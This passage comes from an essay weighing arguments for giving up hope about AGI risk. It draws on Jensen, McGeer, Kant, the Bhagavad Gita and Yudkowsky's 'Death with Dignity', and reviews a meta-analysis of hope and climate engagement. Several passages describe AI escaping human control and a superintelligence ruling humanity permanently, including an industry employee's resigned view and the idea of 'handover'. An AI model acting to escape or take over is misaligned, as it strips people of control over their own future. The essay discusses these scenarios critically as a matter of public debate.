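A person can escape this trap by hoping for more than one thing. Seru (2026), in *Against Desperation*, does not expect a pause or a significant slowdown. She thinks there is a good chance that within three years AI will outperform top experts and will not be aligned as its makers want. But she rejects the idea that humanity will then have lost, and hopes that people can live well alongside such minds if they start treating them decently and keep their promises to them. It is doubtful whether today's models can be mistreated.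 One commenter asked her when in training the mistreatment is supposed to begin, since a model starts out producing gibberish. Still, Seru has given up hope of changing when AGI arrives but hopes to change what happens next. Under the "hope is a prison" stance, she would give up both hopes.

Others recommend giving up hope only briefly. *Wait now what?*, also on LessWrong, asks readers to face the real possibility of extinction and, for a moment, not to hope for a way out. It warns that some people take jobs in AI safety partly to avoid this feeling, and claims that facing death in this way is basically how the Buddha attained enlightenment. A person can do this exercise and still lobby a senator the same day, and may do it better because she is less frightened.

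The premises of the argument from anxiety are true of some people, but they support giving up worry, which a person can do without giving up hope. Someone who worries about AI for an hour a day could instead spend one hour a month writing to legislators. She would do more about AI and have 353 more hours a year for other things. She could still want AGI to go well and believe that it might. Roon himself observed that anxiety makes people less able to act, which is as good a reason for a campaigner to calm down as for anyone else.

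Giving up hope might not end the worry. A parent who still wants her children to grow up, but now believes that nothing can protect them, may be more distressed than before. To get Seneca's peace of mind, she would also have to stop caring about the outcome or stop thinking about it. A dying patient may be wise to do something like that, but it is a lot for a healthy person with decades ahead of her to give up, especially if the danger can still be reduced.

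It is also unclear how many people are in this prison. A 2023 Rethink Priorities poll suggests that most Americans were not. More people may have become worried since the incidents of 2026, but many who want AI slowed seem to live comfortably with that opinion.

### Waiting to be rescued

Hope can also be comfortable, and some of its critics think that is the problem. Their argument runs:

1. People who hope that somebody else will save them tend to leave the work to that person.
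2. Nobody is certain to save us from the dangers of AGI, including the companies that build it and AGI itself.

Therefore people should stop hoping for rescue and act.

The American environmental writer Derrick Jensen made this argument about the destruction of nature in his 2006 essay "Beyond Hope". He defines hope as "a longing for a future condition over which you have no agency". He hopes that his next plane will not crash, because once he is on board he can do nothing about it, but he doesn't hope that he will eat tomorrow, because he will simply eat. He thinks that when people stop hoping for outside help, they are free to start resisting.

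Jensen defines hope as longing for something you cannot affect, so by definition hopeful people do nothing about what they hope for. But in the ordinary sense of the word, people can also hope for things they can affect. A surgeon hopes that her operation will succeed, and the outcome depends partly on her. Jensen's real objection is to hope used as a substitute for action, and he is right that this is common.

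The philosopher Victoria McGeer makes the distinction more carefully in "The Art of Good Hope" (2004). She thinks people could not act as agents without hope, because it lets them keep working towards things just beyond their present powers. But they can hope badly. In wishful hope, a person relies on outside forces to bring about what she wants and neglects what she could do herself. In wilful hope, she pursues her goal so fiercely that she ignores other people and the damage she does on the way. The people Jensen criticises hope wishfully. An AI company's founder hopes wilfully if he is so determined to bring about a wonderful future that he disregards the people who might die on the way.

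A good example of wishful hope comes from inside the industry. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who talked about superintelligence as casually as one might mention the tides. He told her that "we cannot stop" it at this point, and he could see no option for humanity except permanent rule by an AI that he hoped would be benevolent. He did not want this, but he thought it was better than everybody dying.

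This man has given up hope of stopping superintelligence, as the slogan recommends, but this has not made him freer. He now hopes that the machine will be kind, and if humanity is handed over to it, nobody will be able to influence whether that hope comes true. His earlier hope depended partly on people, including him, because he is helping to build superintelligence.

Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three weeks, so her report that such views are common there is an impression. She also discusses Scott Alexander, a more careful supporter of what people there call handover. As she understands him, he would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Meeting that condition would take a great deal of work, and Teslo doubts that anyone could ever be sure it had been met. She also asks where the rest of humanity would get to consent.

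The idea is older than today's companies. Giordano, in *Chiron and the Machines of Loving Grace*, observes that many people accept that AI will inevitably escape human control but are optimistic that it will bring human life into harmony with its surroundings. His title comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan. The poem describes a peaceful world where people have gone back to living among the animals and have no say in what the machines watching over them do.

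The hope that AI companies will rescue us appeals to people who don't trust the machines. O'Sullivan objects that technology leaders call superintelligence inevitable and present themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Citizens who believe both claims can only hope that these leaders are competent. But someone who believes only that AGI is coming still has a reason to demand inspectors and laws.

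If the argument about rescue is sound, it is a reason for more resistance. Anyone who quotes "hope is a prison" in this sense and then tells campaigners to go home has drawn the opposite conclusion from the one the premises support. But it is not a complete argument against hope, because its first premise is true of only some people. Volunteers who hope Congress will pass a law may call their representatives every week because of that hope, and they would have less reason to call if they had no hope of persuading anyone.

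### Duty without hope

A person might accept all this and still worry that hope is an unreliable motive. The argument for relying on duty is:

1. Nobody can know whether her own efforts will change how AGI turns out.
2. A person who acts only while she expects to succeed will stop when the news is bad.
3. A duty does not lapse because success is unlikely.

Therefore people should act from duty, and not because they expect to succeed.

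Roon offered the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, as a model. Its hero, Arjuna, sees his relatives and teachers in the opposing army and refuses to fight. The god Krishna, who is driving Arjuna's chariot, tells him that he has a right to act but no right to the fruits of his action. He should not act for the sake of those fruits or become attached to inaction. Krishna is urging Arjuna to fight, so this is far from advice to do nothing.

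Thezvi, who had not read the Gita, objected to a different passage, in which Krishna says that Arjuna should not mourn anybody because the spirit cannot be destroyed. He pointed out that this would seem to make it fine to kill people. That objection does not apply to the advice about the fruits of action, which is the part roon needed. But the advice helps only people who already know their duty, and AI researchers have to work theirs out without a god to tell them, as Krishna told Arjuna.

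Whether an engineer has a duty to build AGI or a duty to stop it depends on what AGI would probably do to people. In *roon's Heroic Duty*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, roon discusses the risk of extinction with the interviewer Liron Shapira. The subtitle is a question about whether "the Good Guys" will build AGI first. A duty to build it before the bad guys do would make no sense if the result did not matter.

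On 7 March roon gave a second, better reason for relying on duty. People who have committed to something can't keep reconsidering it. A company founder does not ask himself every minute whether he should be doing something else, and a married man does not reconsider his marriage whenever another woman walks past. Roon also argued that if Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American atomic bomb laboratory, had been paralysed by doubt, he would have left the bomb to the Germans.

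The example works against him because there was no German bomb to fear. Joseph Rotblat had kept checking whether the reason for his duty still held, and he left the American project once he learned that it didn't. Thezvi agrees that commitment matters and that a person doing important work may need something like faith from day to day, but he thinks she should be able to step outside it when circumstances change or she learns something important. In his view, people should hardly ever reconsider a marriage, but they should readily reconsider building AGI or trying to stop it.

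#### What Kant thought we may hope

Immanuel Kant put duty at the center of his ethics, but he still thought people needed hope. He says that all the interests of reason come down to three questions, one of which is "What may I hope?" In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, he argues that we have a duty to improve the world for later generations, and that doubts drawn from history do not cancel this duty unless someone proves improvement impossible. He adds that without the hope of better times, people would never have felt a serious desire to do anything for the common good.

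Kant's view requires one correction to the argument from duty. A person can have a duty to try something unlikely, but not to do something she knows to be impossible. As long as she wants the goal and believes it possible, she hopes for it, whether or not hope motivates her. A nurse may sit up with a very sick child because it is her job, and still hope that the child will live.

Caring about the result also helps her choose between methods. Suppose one campaign has a 10% chance of getting a dangerous system inspected and another has a 1% chance. Someone indifferent to the outcome would have no reason to prefer the first. The Gita seems to allow for such a preference, since it also praises skill in action.

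#### Death with dignity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known person to have said publicly that he no longer expects humanity to survive AGI. On 1 April 2022 he posted an essay announcing a new strategy for the institute, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, so people should help it die with a little more dignity. The date made some readers wonder whether he was joking, and he teased them about it at the end of the essay.

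Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's odds of survival, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Doubling the odds earns one unit, or bit:

bits of dignity = log₂(odds after ÷ odds before)

| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Dignity gained | Expected lives saved, out of 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 1 bit | 830,000 |
| 1% | 2% | about 1 bit | 83 million |
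| 50% | 67% | about 1 bit | 1.4 billion |

The scale is meant for people who think the chance of survival is close to zero. It registers their best work, which would hardly show on a scale of percentages. It would be a bad way to compare work on AI with work on another danger, because it treats 830,000 expected lives and 1.4 billion as equal. But for one person facing one danger, the action that earns the most dignity is also the one that makes survival most likely.

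Yudkowsky's essay is therefore a version of the argument about duty, although it puts more weight on results than roon's does. He stopped expecting success but found another reason to do the same work, so the essay doesn't support people who want to stop trying. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt. By the definition used here, he had not quite given up hope, since he still wanted humanity to survive and did not put the chance at exactly zero.

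He also describes a kind of hope that does confine people. Those who can't bear the odds assume something convenient, for example that alignment will be easy, and plan for that world. Then they assume something else. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being right, is planning for a world that has a 0.8% chance of being real.

The philosopher Philip Pettit seems to recommend something like what Yudkowsky warns against. In "Hope and Its Place in Mind" (2004), he compares hope with precaution. A cautious family may budget as if a repair will cost more than they expect, so that a surprise doesn't ruin them. Similarly, Pettit thinks, a hopeful person acts as if a good outcome is more likely than her evidence suggests, so that she doesn't lose heart at every piece of bad news. A campaigner whose estimate of the chance of a treaty goes from 8% to 2% and back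 within a month will do better work if she doesn't resign each time it falls.

Both can be right, because they are concerned with different decisions. She can ignore the monthly estimate when deciding whether to turn up on Monday. When she divides the campaign's money between the treaty and preparing for a world without one, she should use the most honest estimate she has.

### Whether hopeful people do more

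Whether hope helps people to act is an empirical question. Psychologists have studied it mostly in relation to climate change, where some critics call comforting hope "hopium", a blend of hope and opium. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, combined the results of 46 studies from 38 publications. The studies measured engagement in many ways, including support for climate policies, campaigning, eating less meat and adapting farms to drier weather.

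Researchers measured both people's hope and their engagement in 39 of the studies. The average correlation was 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. That is weak, since hope would account for only about 3% of the variation in engagement. The correlation depended heavily on what people were hopeful about.

| What people were hopeful about | Average correlation with engagement | Studies |
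|---|---|---|
| actions they could take, alone or with others | 0.40 | 7 |
| a goal or solution | 0.26 | 13 |
| a message they had just read or seen | 0.25 | 9 |
| life in general | 0.20 | 3 |
| climate change in general | 0.13 | 9 |
| the problem not being serious, or solving itself | −0.40 | 5 |

This pattern fits McGeer's distinction fairly well. People who were hopeful about what they could do themselves were the most engaged. People who were hopeful because they thought nothing needed to be done were much less engaged than average, so the kind of hope Jensen attacks is associated with passivity.

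Correlations cannot show that hope makes people act. Campaigning may make people hopeful, or confidence in their own abilities may make them both hopeful and active. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which the link between hope and engagement disappeared or reversed once the researchers controlled for people's belief that their efforts could work.

Experiments are better evidence, but their results are less encouraging. Geiger and colleagues analysed 33 attempts to make people more hopeful. On average, these raised engagement by 0.08 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who had received a typical hopeful message would be more engaged than a randomly chosen person who had not about 52% of the time. The most common messages, which said that society could deal with climate change, had an effect of 0.05, which could easily be chance. Two messages that told people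 how they personally could contribute had a larger effect, 0.18, but that could also be chance.

The largest effect, 0.49, came from two longer programmes, a training course and a climate simulation, but neither study had a control group. The researchers only compared participants before and after, so something else may have caused the change, and people who sign up for a course may be ready to do more anyway.

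Perhaps the messages achieved little because they did not make people much more hopeful. They raised hope by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. Multiplying that by the correlation of 0.18 gives a predicted rise in engagement of about 0.06, close to the 0.08 that the experiments found. But if hope caused the rise in engagement, the messages that raised hope most should also have raised engagement most. They did so only if one counts a single extreme result, from one of the two longer programmes. Geiger and colleagues therefore think that hope may be a side effect of whatever makes people act.

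These findings give little reason to expect a hopeful message to start a movement, and they also count against the claim that "hope is a prison." If hope in general kept people passive, the hopeful messages should have reduced engagement, but on average they raised it slightly. The only kind that may have reduced it told people that conditions could stay as they are if the world acted. The effect was −0.19, but the researchers compared these messages with frightening ones about severe damage, so the fear may have motivated people while the reassurance did nothing.

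#### From climate change to AI

These results may not apply to AI. Most of the participants were students or members of the general public in rich countries, especially the United States, and only one study looked at committed climate activists. The people with the most influence over AGI are legislators, senior researchers and company executives, and it is unknown whether hope affects them in the same way.

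The actions are different too. Somebody worried about the climate can take the bus tomorrow, and 16 of the 46 studies looked at private choices of this kind. Somebody worried about superintelligence can do very little except join with others or try to influence those in power. The studies found no clear difference between private and public action, which is mildly reassuring, but few of them recorded what people did, and most relied on what people said they had done or intended to do.

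Progress on AGI risk is also harder to see than progress on climate change. Climate damage is a matter of degree, so campaigners can prevent some of it and measure their progress in tonnes of carbon. If the danger from AGI is a single catastrophe, campaigners may work for years without knowing whether they have made it less likely. That may make hope harder to sustain, or more important for keeping people involved. Only three of the climate experiments measured engagement some time after the hopeful message or course, so they provide very little evidence for either possibility.

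Inaction also means different things for climate and AI. Most climate scientists would say that a person who hopes climate change will resolve itself is mistaken, but a person who expects AGI to be harmless may be right, and if so she has no reason to campaign. Researchers running an experiment on AI would also have to decide what counts as engagement, since well-informed people campaign both for a pause and against one.

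Messages about keeping things as they are may be weak, which could matter a good deal to campaigners because many of them are asking for just that. A halt prevents a catastrophe and otherwise leaves people with the AI they already have. If the climate result holds for AI, campaigners might do better to describe what a slower pace would make possible, such as medical AI that doctors have had time to test.

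A fairly simple experiment could test the claim directly. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. They would tell the first that AGI is inevitable, and the second that governments could still stop it and how to contact a legislator. The third would read a neutral article about AI. The fourth would get only the legislator's contact details, which would help separate the effect of hope from the effect of having those details. A month later, the researchers would count how many people in each group had written a letter, on either side of the issue.
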